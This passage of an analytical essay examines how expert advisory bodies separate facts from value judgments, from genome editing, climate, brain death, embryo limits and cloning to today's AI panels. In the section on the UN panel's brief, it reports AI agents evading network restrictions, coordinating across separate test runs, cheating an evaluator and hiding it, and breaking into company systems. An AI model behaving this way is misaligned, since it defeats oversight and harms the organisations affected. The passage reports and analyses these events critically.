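Later events suggest otherwise. The organisers of a third summit wrote in 2023 that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being, and five years after the commission's report no regulator had approved a clinical use. A strict list of conditions gives a regulator good grounds to refuse. In 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium, while a few American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing.

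The WHO committee reported in 2021. Its recommendations included a registry of studies and a way to report illegal ones, but it left each country to decide whether to allow heritable editing. Most had already decided. In a survey published in 2020, the philosopher Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited the practice, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. Neither the WHO committee nor the commission gave countries a comparably detailed account of the case for keeping their bans. The commission could have reduced any bias by describing the other paths with the same care, including embryo testing, donated eggs and a permanent prohibition.

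### The climate panel and "dangerous" warming

The best-known limit is the IPCC's rule that its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, which the United Nations reused in 2025 for its scientific panel on AI. IPCC authors may estimate how far a carbon tax would cut emissions and what it would cost, but they may not recommend one. Governments also approve each report's summary line by line, so they can remove statements they regard as recommendations and others they simply dislike.

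The rule was hardest to apply to the word "dangerous." In the 1992 climate treaty, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define the term. Naming a dangerous temperature would have required the panel to make a value judgment on behalf of the whole world, but if it had ignored the word, its reports would have missed the question the treaty raised.

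In 2001 its authors found a way between these. They wrote that deciding what is dangerous is a value judgment for political processes, and they set out five "reasons for concern" to inform it:

- harm to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs
- extreme weather
- unequal effects on different regions and groups
- total damage worldwide
- large, abrupt changes, such as the loss of an ice sheet

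A chart gave each reason a column that changed from white through yellow to red as the temperature rose. The separate columns let readers decide how much weight to give each reason. The 2014 version showed that another 2°C of warming would bring a very high risk to some threatened systems but only a moderate risk when damage was added up worldwide. A government that cared most about coral reefs and one that cared most about the world economy could read the same chart and favour different limits.

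Critics doubted that this was neutral, because experts had to judge where yellow became red. Some governments objected to the chart as too subjective, and the panel left it out of its 2007 report. Several of the scientists involved published an updated version in a journal in 2009, and the panel brought the chart back in 2014 with written criteria for each colour. The criteria still contained mixed terms such as "severe". In 2017, the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown objected more generally that the panel cannot be useful to policymakers without favouring some policies over others.

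The panel's scenarios raise the same doubt as the genome commission's path. Of 116 scenarios in the 2014 report that gave a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C, 101 relied on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century, mostly by burning plants for energy and burying the carbon. Hardly anyone had done this on a large scale. The social scientists Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued that the scenarios made the technology seem a normal part of climate policy before anyone had debated it.

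The columns were not completely neutral, and probably could not have been, but they made it clear that setting a limit was a choice. Governments agreed on 2°C in 2010, and in 2015 they promised to aim for 1.5°C, partly because small island states insisted on it. They then asked the panel to compare the two, which it did in 2018. A credible comparison would have been harder to write if the panel had declared 2°C safe in 2001.

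### Who took over the question

The limits held up best when someone specific had been named to take up the questions an advisory body left out. The JCVI suggested who should consider schooling, and the climate treaty had already given governments the job of deciding what was dangerous. In both cases, those named accepted most of the technical findings and could concentrate on what the findings left open. The Asilomar organisers named nobody to deal with weapons or gene therapy, and the genome editing groups often invoked "society", which is not a body that can meet and make decisions.

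This comparison is somewhat too favourable to the British and climate cases, because both successors already existed and wanted an answer. In 1975 the National Commission was new, and Congress had already given it more urgent work. The Asilomar organisers could still have sent the Commission or Congress a list of what they had left out. That would have taken little time and would not have endangered their agreement on safety.

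Leaving a question to a later body helps less when the first body has to answer it to do its own work. Choosing a level of containment, for example, involves deciding how much risk the neighbours should bear. Similarly, a body can't call a benefit too small without deciding how large it would need to be. The JCVI could have stated the smallest health benefit that would have justified a universal offer, so that the chief medical officers knew how much the benefits to schooling had to add.

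## What happened when the facts changed after the advice was given?

If advisers state how much benefit or risk would change their minds, later readers can tell whether new evidence should change the advice. Few bodies have done so. In 1981 American advisers justified their definition of death with a biological claim that later evidence undermined. In 1984 a British committee set a limit on embryo research that no laboratory came close to reaching for more than thirty years. In 1997 American advisers on human cloning expected the facts to change and asked for a ban with an expiry date.

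### Brain death

A ventilator can keep oxygen in the blood of someone whose brain has stopped working, so the heart, which doesn't need signals from the brain, can keep beating. By 1981 doctors widely regarded such patients as dead, and 27 states had passed laws that agreed, in varying words. The President's Commission's *Defining Death* (1981) proposed one model law for every state. Under it, a person would be dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors would have to follow "accepted medical standards" to decide whether this had happened.

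The commissioners distinguished four levels at which a law could define death, and chose the second.

| Level | Example from 1981 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The body permanently stops functioning as an integrated whole | The President's Council on Bioethics proposed another concept in 2008 |
| General standard | Irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain | The model law has kept this wording; an attempt to revise it stopped in 2023 |
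| Criteria | Deep coma, no reflexes, no unaided breathing | Neurologists published guidelines in 1995 and updated them in 2010 and 2023 |
| Tests | Checking whether the pupils respond to light | Neurologists updated these along with the criteria |

They kept criteria and tests out of the law because doctors had revised them repeatedly since 1968. The criteria and tests appeared instead in the Medical Consultants on the Diagnosis of Death's *Guidelines for the Determination of Death* (1981), which 56 specialists signed and the commission printed as an appendix but did not formally adopt. Under the guidelines, a doctor had to find the cause of the coma, rule out drugs and extreme cold, and test the brainstem reflexes. The doctor also had to disconnect the ventilator for about ten minutes, while still supplying oxygen, to see whether rising carbon dioxide made the patient breathe. The loss of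 function then had to last, usually for another 6 to 24 hours.

The commissioners also wanted the law to reflect what death is. They argued that the brain integrates the body, and that without it organs may keep working for a while but no longer form a living whole. On this view, heartbeat and breathing had only ever been signs of that wholeness, and a ventilator could produce them after the wholeness was gone. The commissioners considered the objection that patients who had lost all brain function were dying but not yet dead, and replied that a ventilator replaces the breathing muscles but not the many other functions of the brainstem. They also reported that an adult's heart usually stopped within two to ten days of losing all brain function, whatever doctors did.

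In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon published evidence against this reason. He had found about 175 cases in which the body of someone diagnosed as brain dead kept going for at least a week, and had enough detail to analyse 56 of them. One patient, diagnosed in childhood, had been kept going for more than 14 years by then, and his heart stopped in 2004, after about 20 years. Some of these bodies healed wounds and fought infections. Pregnant women had carried fetuses for weeks, and children had grown.

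Defenders of the standard replied that some of the patients might not have been brain dead, and that such cases were very rare. Two neurologists called the cases "anecdotes yearning for a denominator". *Taking the pulse of brain death* (Gambardella, Nappi and colleagues, 2024) later provided that denominator by pooling studies of 1,610 patients. Their bodies survived for 8 days on average and 19.5 years at most. The paper found nine misdiagnoses, including a newborn who recovered fully, but nobody whose body had lasted a week or more after brain death recovered.

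The commission's forecast was therefore about right for a typical patient, but that does not make its reasoning sound. It claimed that a body without a working brain cannot be an integrated whole, and one well-documented exception is enough to refute that claim, however short the average survival. Nobody knows how common exceptions would be, because doctors usually withdraw the ventilator or remove organs soon after the diagnosis.

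The President's Council on Bioethics' *Controversies in the Determination of Death* (2008) conceded much of this. Most members still thought that these patients were dead, but many wanted a better argument than integration. They proposed that a living organism must be open to its surroundings and act on them to get what it needs. A conscious person does this, and so does an unconscious person who breathes unaided, but a patient whose whole brain has failed is neither conscious nor able to breathe unaided. A few members thought that doctors should treat such patients as alive until the heart stops.

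The philosopher Alfonso Gómez-Lobo, one of the doubters, pointed out that some conscious people have no drive to breathe. This objection seems weak, because the new account treats consciousness as a sufficient sign of life. It is harder to see why an automatic drive to breathe counts as dealing with the world when fighting an infection does not. *Rethinking Brain Death* (2023) tries a third account, in which a living body must itself be the main source of its own integration.

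When people replace the reason and keep the conclusion, they may have wanted the conclusion anyway. One possible motive here is organ donation, since surgeons may not take vital organs from the living, and most organs from dead donors in the United States came from people declared dead by this standard. A more charitable explanation is that correctly diagnosed patients still do not regain consciousness or breathe unaided, which is probably what matters most to families and doctors. The difficulty with this explanation is that the commissioners had refused to define death as the loss of consciousness. They thought that definition would count Karen Quinlan as dead, although the young woman had breathed on her own through years of unconsciousness.

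Leaving the tests to doctors had one advantage, which was that the tests could be revised without legislation. *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death* lists three editions of the neurologists' guidelines, and none needed a vote in any legislature. But in 1981 the consultants had also settled a value question in a single sentence. The law required the loss of "all functions" of the brain, and they wrote that only functions detectable by clinical examination were relevant. In some patients who pass every test for brain death, part of the brain still releases a hormone that controls how much urine the kidneys produce. Current guidelines allow doctors to declare these patients dead, although the law, read literally, does not. No test can show whether that hormone matters, because the answer depends on which functions one thinks a living human being must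 have.

In 2020 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, set out to revise the wording. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes proposals that ranged from matching the law to the guidelines to abandoning the idea of brain death. One draft would have replaced the standard of losing all brain functions with one of permanent coma, no unaided breathing and no brainstem reflexes. NCBC and USCCB (2023), a Catholic bioethics centre and the US bishops' conference, objected that this was only "partial brain death". A review of 41 organisations' views, publicised by NYU Langone, found that most medical organisations wanted the law to match practice, but the American College of Physicians asked for one clarification and otherwise supported the 1981 text (*New ACP paper addresses ethical issues in determining death*, 2023).

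The drafters paused their work in 2023 without agreement. *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024), written by three of their leaders, notes that revising an existing law meets different obstacles from writing one where none exists. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) blames the original compromise. It argues that the model law avoided the philosophical question so that every state could accept it, and that the resulting ambiguity now has to be resolved. Clinton seems right about the source of the ambiguity, but she also counts 37 states that use the model law, and fewer might have adopted one that committed them to a theory of death. If integration had been written into the text, Shewmon's cases would have given lawyers a direct argument against the law.

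The dispute has since reached an earlier stage of care. *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (Ma, 2026) reports that in June the parents of a two-year-old girl were suing a hospital to stop it from testing her for brain death. A state legislator who supported them said, "This is not settled science." The prognosis after brain death is about as settled as anything in medicine, but whether a body in that condition is dead remains unsettled, and more science may not resolve the question.

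Doctors face a similar problem with the older standard. *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein, 2026) describes new guidelines for a procedure that keeps blood flowing through organs during retrieval. A doctor who is not on the transplant team declares the donor dead because circulation has stopped for good, and surgeons then use a pump to restore circulation to part of the body. Bioethicists ask whether the loss of circulation was irreversible if a surgeon could reverse it.

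### The 14-day limit

The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, and in 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by Mary Warnock to advise on the technique. Its members disagreed about the moral status of embryos. They decided to ask how people ought to treat an embryo in a laboratory, instead of answering directly when a human life or a person begins. Their 1984 report recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making later research a crime. Three of the 16 members opposed any research on embryos.

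Anne McLaren, the committee's developmental biologist, helped it find a marker, the primitive streak. This line of cells appears at about 14 or 15 days and shows where the body's axis will be. After that an embryo can no longer split into identical twins, so this is arguably when there is first one definite individual. The committee also set the limit as a number of days, because days are easy to count and a limit that inspectors could check would reassure the public.

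The streak is a biological fact, but its moral importance is a disputable value premise. A flatworm cut in half can become two flatworms, yet it is one individual before the cut. The 14-day limit was also less tied to the streak than it looks. An American ethics board had proposed 14 days in 1979 because an embryo normally finishes implanting in the womb around that point. Britain's professional body for obstetricians had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form. Warnock's committee admitted that no single stage of development determined where the limit should be, but thought the law needed a precise line.

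Parliament adopted the limit in 1990, and more than a dozen countries have used the same one. For decades it did not restrict researchers in practice, because embryos in the laboratory rarely survived much beyond a week. Scientists who thought the limit too strict had no experiments to give up, and people who thought it too generous could see that nobody was approaching it. The rule's broad acceptance in those years is therefore weak evidence that people agreed with its reasoning.

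In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York kept human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the 14-day limit. Three years later, Chinese scientists grew monkey embryos to about day 20. Researchers are interested in the two weeks after day 14 because the embryo forms its basic body plan then, and mistakes at this stage may explain some miscarriages and birth defects.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, prohibited research beyond 14 days until 2021. When it removed the prohibition, it asked regulators and scientific academies to lead public discussions, and said a specialised review could consider longer experiments case by case where the public and the law supported them. It did not propose a new limit, and critics thought this left researchers without a clear stopping point. In 2023 the Health Council of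 the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days, and in November 2024 the HFEA, the British regulator, backed the same limit.

The facts behind Warnock's line had not changed. The primitive streak still appears at about the same time, and twinning still ends then. But keeping the limit now meant giving up much more in research. That should make no difference to someone who thinks that a human individual exists from day 14 and that nobody may experiment on one. It should matter to someone who accepted 14 days as a fair compromise between research and respect for embryos. The 1984 report appealed to both kinds of reader, so its text alone cannot show whether the limit ought to move.

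Supporters of a 28-day limit point out that researchers can obtain tissue from terminated pregnancies from about that age, so they have less need to grow embryos for longer. That reason concerns what scientists need, whereas Warnock's marker was at least meant to be about what the embryo is. By day 28 the heart has begun to beat and the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord is closing, but the embryo has nothing like the nervous system it would need to feel pain. Someone who thinks only sentience matters could reasonably accept 28 days, but that argument would also permit a much later limit.

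Warnock was wary of reopening the question after 2016, partly because opponents of all embryo research might use the debate to win back what they had lost. British law still sets the limit at 14 days, and only Parliament can change it.

Meanwhile, scientists have learned to build structures from stem cells that resemble embryos. These models have no date of fertilisation to count from, and some skip early stages, so one that is a few days old may resemble a two-week embryo. British law did not clearly cover them, while Australia's regulator decided in 2021 that one type counted as an embryo. In its 2025 update, the stem cell society called for oversight of all three-dimensional models and a defined end point for each experiment. It also ruled out growing a model until it could survive as a baby. A limit counted in days does not work for these models, but one based on what has developed could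 still apply.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult sheep's cell. President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to advise on cloning people. Its members included James Childress, who had sat on the fetal tissue panel, and Alexander Capron, who had directed the staff that worked on the definition of death.

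*Cloning Human Beings*, published that June, called it morally unacceptable "at this time" for anyone to try to create a child by cloning. The reason the commissioners agreed on was danger to the fetus and the child, since Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. They asked Congress for a ban that would lapse after three to five years. Before the ban lapsed, an oversight body would report on the state of the science and on the ethical and social questions. This was a review clause, a date or event on which advice lapses or must be reconsidered.

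Daniel Callahan, a founder of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, criticised the report that autumn in "Cloning: The Work Not Done". Witnesses had told the commissioners that cloning would burden children with another person's identity or turn them into products. Others had defended it as a matter of reproductive freedom. The report set out these arguments but did not decide between them. It concluded that cloning was wrong while it was dangerous, which hardly anyone denied, but left open whether it would still be wrong once it was safe.

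Relying on safety also does not avoid moral questions altogether. The commissioners, like the Nuffield Council on mitochondrial donation, did not say how safe would be safe enough. It is also unclear whom the danger harms. A cloned child born with a serious illness would never have existed without cloning, so it is hard to say that cloning made the child worse off, unless its life is so bad that it would be better not to live at all. Most people still think it wrong to create children who are likely to be ill, but this is a moral premise rather than a finding from the research on sheep.

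The case for the commission's approach is nonetheless fairly strong. The commission had only 90 days, and the disagreements about identity and reproductive freedom were long-standing. A ban seemed urgent, and the members could support one without deciding whether a safe technique, which did not exist, would be acceptable. They also said plainly what their advice depended on, so readers of the cloning report, unlike people who saw only the payments board's conclusion, could tell that better safety data would reopen the question.

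With little extra effort, the commission could also have asked each member what he or she would say if cloning became as safe as IVF, and printed the answers without trying to reconcile them. Congress would then have known whether the objection was temporary or whether some members had a permanent objection that they had expressed as a temporary one.

Five years later, in 2002, the President's Council unanimously opposed cloning to produce children and gave reasons in its report that would still apply if the technique were safe. This showed that a federal body could reach a moral conclusion, but it does not prove that the earlier commission could have done the same. The council had different members and more time, and its chairman, Leon Kass, had already published a well-known essay against cloning.

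Nobody tested the review clause, because Congress did not pass the ban. Clinton proposed a bill with a five-year limit in 1997, but legislators could not agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. Cloning has remained dangerous. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first two monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. In 2024 a team reported a rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years, the only survivor from 113 cloned embryos. If Congress had passed a five-year ban in 1997, safety alone would have justified renewing it every time so far.

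The main weakness of a clause that makes a ban lapse, though, is that renewal is not automatic. If Congress had been too divided to act in 2002, cloning would have become legal while it was still dangerous. A National Academy of Sciences panel avoided this problem that year. It also recommended a ban because of the danger, with a review within five years, but its ban would stay in force unless new evidence showed that cloning was likely to be safe and a national debate supported reconsidering it. Choosing between these clauses is a value judgment, because it decides which side loses if legislators do nothing.

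A review can also depend on an event instead of a date. In 1981 the President's Commission could have asked for a review of its reasoning if doctors documented several brain-dead patients whose bodies kept functioning for more than a month. Shewmon's cases would have met that condition ten years before the President's Council took them up. Warnock's committee could have asked Parliament to reconsider the limit once a laboratory had kept an embryo alive for ten days, which would have started the discussion in 2016. It would have made sense to keep the existing rule in force during either review, because families and surgeons need to know who is dead while the experts argue, and a gap in the embryo law would have left researchers with no limit.

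## How do today's AI advisory bodies divide the work?

A review clause works only if somebody watches for the event that triggers it. For AI, governments and companies have given that job, and the value judgments that go with it, to very different kinds of bodies. Some are technical panels whose members are not allowed to make recommendations. Others answer questions of fact and value at the same meeting. The trust that helps to govern the AI company Anthropic chooses company directors, so it is not an advisory body, but it does some of the work that other companies give to ethics boards.

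| Body | Who finds the facts | Who makes the value judgments | Who decides | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel, since 2026 | 40 experts, from existing research | Governments, but in places the panel too | Governments | Reports, briefs, names of donors |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | More than 100 experts | Governments, though the writers select the risks | Governments | The full report |
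| EU scientific panel | Independent experts | The panel, on whether to raise an alert | European Commission | Members' declarations of interests |
| EU advisory forum | Companies, civil society, researchers, agencies | The same members | European Commission | A yearly report |
| EU expert group, 2018–19 | 52 members from business, universities and civil society | The same members | European Commission, later EU legislators | Guidelines and recommendations |
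| Google's council, 2019 | Nobody, as it never met | Nobody | Google | The members' names |
| Axon's ethics board, 2018–22 | Members, with information from Axon | Members | Axon | Reports, and one vote count |
| OpenAI's well-being council, since 2025 | OpenAI's staff and the members | Members advise | OpenAI | The members' names; some advice through the press |
| Anthropic's trust, since 2023 | Anthropic's staff | Directors, most of whom the trust chose | Anthropic's board and managers | Appointments and an outline of the rules |
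| West Midlands Police committee, since 2019 | Police data analysts | Members advise | The chief constable | Minutes and project papers |

### The UN panel and its rule against recommendations

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied, and no country has more than two members. The panel summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its reports, like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The value judgments should fall to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of all UN member states that first met in Geneva in July 2026. But the Dialogue cannot make rules either, so in practice each government has to decide for itself.

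The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, and its first full report is due in 2027. At the UN briefing that day, a reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role. He thought recommendations would politicise its work and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa added that leaving them out made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

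The panel did not follow this rule as strictly as its co-chairs suggested. In the preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous dialogue between developers, governments and scientists. It wrote that the UN Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI may help countries pool resources. It also wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and that the arrival of AI agents "demands action".

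These passages differ in strength. "May help" is a weak forecast that any technical panel could make. "Are needed" sounds like a recommendation, but the panel tied it to the goal of protecting rights to privacy, health and safety. Most governments have already accepted such rights in treaties, so the panel could fairly say it borrowed a value premise rather than adding one.

The platform is harder to defend as a finding. The panel considered it promising because it would be continuous and universally inclusive, but someone who cared more about getting companies to speak frankly about dangerous abilities might prefer a small closed meeting. The panel also admitted that there is still little evidence about how well governance instruments work, and it started from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" for risks of this scale. It did say the platform would complement existing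 venues, but a more neutral account would have compared how well the platform and those venues serve several goals, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch's mapmakers would.

In a passage about children, the panel seems to have argued against a policy without using the word "should". It wrote that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with useful applications in education and healthcare and would not protect adults. Both claims are technical, and both are probably true. Whether they are enough to reject a ban depends on how the harm it would prevent compares with the benefits that would be lost. The panel did not make that comparison, although the same chapter includes the death of a 14-year-old boy who had confided in a chatbot. A minister could easily conclude that scientists had rejected a ban.

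The panel described its analysis as "balanced", meaning that it evaluated data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". That is a reasonable standard for reading a study, but it doesn't help in choosing which studies to include. The panel also said it had concentrated on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. Deciding what is "pressing" takes both technical and value judgments. Two experts could agree on every figure about deepfakes and job losses and still disagree about which deserves more space.

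The General Assembly limited the panel to the non-military domain, and the panel took this to exclude chemical and biological misuse as well, so far as it concerns the military. Governments have discussed one part of the excluded subject, autonomous weapons, since 2014 under a separate treaty on conventional weapons. But the division suits AI badly, because a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an army. A government deciding how widely to share such a model needs to know about both uses, and the panel may assess only the civilian one.

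The Tech Policy Press article *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticised the panel for describing how a few firms and countries control computing power, data and talent without proposing reforms to redistribute that control. The panel's mandate rules out such proposals, so this is really an objection to how the General Assembly divided the work.

The panel's November brief on AI capacity seems closer to what an honest broker would write. According to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN Innovation Network, the panel found that building the most advanced models is only one way to benefit from AI. Countries can choose other ways to suit their needs, resources and priorities.

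### Is the UN panel independent?

If the panel does make some value judgments, it matters more who its members are and who pays for their work. A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown it was independent of either companies or governments. The panel had named its donors, Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund (a private fund that grew out of technology wealth), but it had not disclosed the amounts or conditions of their funding, or its members' interests.

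Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the panel.

They also pointed out that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own systems, yet bases many of its claims about AI capabilities on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This is hard to avoid while outsiders have limited access to the leading models, but the panel could still have marked which findings depend on a company's own claims.

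They also complained that the panel emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk without explaining why. They thought it had covered the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause much less thoroughly. This seems somewhat overstated, since the panel gave two of its seven subject chapters to human rights, democracy, culture and child safety. But they are right that the panel did not explain how it ranked its topics.

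Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, traces part of the problem to the panel's creation. Having represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, Oweke writes that these countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that left the panel's leaders to write their own rules of procedure. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

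The panel had already addressed one of the critics' questions in its FAQ, which states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Governments therefore cannot edit them line by line, as they do the climate panel's summaries. The FAQ also says that members must disclose potential conflicts of interest. This may help the panel manage conflicts, but readers cannot check unpublished disclosures.

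In September a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, repeated that the panel's UN secretariat does not direct its scientific work. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The Byline Times, a British newspaper, had investigated the panel's links to donors who had financed companies the panel assessed.

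The panel's statements also don't make clear how its members settle disagreements. Ressa gave a partial answer at the July briefing, when she called the report the floor of the members' concern because 40 people who must agree tend to move towards the centre. The panel's disclaimer describes a slightly weaker form of agreement, a broad consensus in which no member has to endorse every point.

Publishing only what nearly everyone accepts makes false alarms less likely and missed warnings more likely, so choosing to do it is a value judgment about inductive risk. That choice may suit a new panel that needs the trust of governments with very different politics. But the panel's mandate also includes documenting disagreement, and a government preparing for an unlikely disaster would want to know what the ten most worried members thought. Tucker and colleagues proposed that the panel publish competing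 views, the evidence for each and how strong that evidence is. They also proposed pooling funds, so that nobody could link one donor's money to one report, and setting up a standing committee on conflicts of interest.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a stricter design. Its expert committee would have no members with direct ties to industry or government. Companies and civil society groups would each have a separate advisory council, and up to three experts with industry ties could join each working group. This would keep industry knowledge available without giving companies' employees a say over the final assessment. It might also keep some of the people who know the newest systems best off the committee, since the leading developers are companies.

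### Which cause to write about

The panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, shows how the choice of subject can favour one policy over another. The brief concerned AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR and wider research, and did not investigate the events itself.

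In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had treated corporate misconduct as a technical mystery. In their view, the agents did what their developers had built them to do, because the company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak. They wanted the panel to ask who had built and deployed the system and with what incentives. They also thought companies' liability was reason enough to act, without relying on disputed forecasts of catastrophe.

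In the press release for the brief, Bengio said three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The critics focused mostly on the environment. If all three conditions were necessary, evidence alone cannot show which one was "the" cause. People usually blame the condition they think somebody should have controlled, as when an investigator blames a fire on faulty wiring rather than the oxygen in the room.

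The panel acknowledged basic cybersecurity failures but said it was more serious that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. This ranking depends partly on a forecast about more capable agents and partly on a judgment about how much possible future harm should count.

The critics seem right that a court can hold a company liable without deciding whether its agents have intentions. But as the panel noted in the brief, some losses could be too large for one firm to cover. A government can rely on lawsuits afterwards if it expects only modest damage, but it has more reason to want safeguards first if it expects a disaster. Even a choice between legal remedies therefore depends partly on the forecast of damage.

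The panel again avoided recommendations. It offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, and gave no probability for a severe loss of control. The choice of examples is not entirely neutral, because aviation and nuclear power are among the most closely inspected industries in the world, and using them as models makes outside inspection look natural.

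*How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) made a related complaint about the preliminary report. The panel had defined AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who design and train them. Salvaggio argued that this attempt at neutrality was itself political, because governments may adopt policies that overlook the same people. Salvaggio praised the panel for writing, on page 38, that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. But lawmakers are probably more likely to copy the definition than that finding.

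### The safety report and the EU's two groups

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This limit was partly practical, because the first edition had covered much more ground, but deciding that these risks most deserve a shared international assessment is a value judgment.

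The UN panel cites the safety report several times, including for its claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The two also share a chairman and much of their evidence, so a mistake in the earlier report could easily reappear in the later one. Governments should therefore be careful about treating them as independent confirmations.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives its scientific panel more influence over what regulators do. The panel's experts must be independent of AI providers and publicly declare their interests. They advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, and can send the office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then ask the model's provider for documents or evaluate the model.

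Deciding how much evidence justifies suspicion is again a value judgment, but it causes little trouble here because an alert only starts an inquiry. The Commission still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The Act also created an advisory forum for companies, start-ups, civil society groups and academics, with permanent seats for the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and for three standards organisations. The forum's role is to provide technical expertise as well as advice, so the Act separates the forum from the panel by who sits on them rather than by whether they handle facts or values. A company on the forum can dispute a risk estimate and argue about acceptable risk in the same document. The Commission has to distinguish the two kinds of argument and combine the forum's advice with the panel's.

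### The EU's missing red lines

An earlier European body had no such separation. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to write ethics guidelines for AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the members, counted only four ethicists among them. He and a machine-learning expert from the retailer Zalando had to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Candidates included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens.

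The guidelines, published in April 2019, described "critical concerns" instead of red lines. Metzinger wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* that the group's chairman, a former president of Nokia, had asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and other members who wanted a positive vision had then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. Metzinger called the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague, and accused industry of using ethical debate to delay regulation.

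He also defended the guidelines as the best available anywhere at the time and thought Europe should build on them. Members with a kinder view of the group could point to its next report, in June 2019, which recommended a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale. Voluntary guidelines may have been the wrong place for a prohibition anyway. The AI Act later banned several uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, though it does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

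Dropping the phrase "red lines" did not stop legislators from drawing some of the lines themselves, but it made the advice less clear. People could accept the label "critical concern" whether they wanted a ban, a warning or more research, so a reader in 2019 could not tell how many of the 52 members thought social scoring was always wrong. Nor could the reader tell whether the opponents of red lines disagreed with the bans or only thought the guidelines should not contain them.

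### Boards inside companies

Google's 2019 advisory council ended nine days after the company announced it, without giving any advice. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against the appointment of Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Others thought a council on values needed members with varied political views. Google had chosen the members without explaining whose values they were supposed to bring, so it had no agreed standard for answering either side. The company has since relied mainly on internal reviews.

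Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, started an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members included lawyers, computer scientists, civil liberties advocates and former police officers. In 2019 the board advised against facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. The board wrote that the technology was not yet reliable enough, and that before anyone used it, it should at least be far more accurate, and equally accurate across races and genders. The board also wanted evidence of real benefits and a say for the communities concerned. This was mostly good conditional advice, although the board didn't put a number on "far more accurate".

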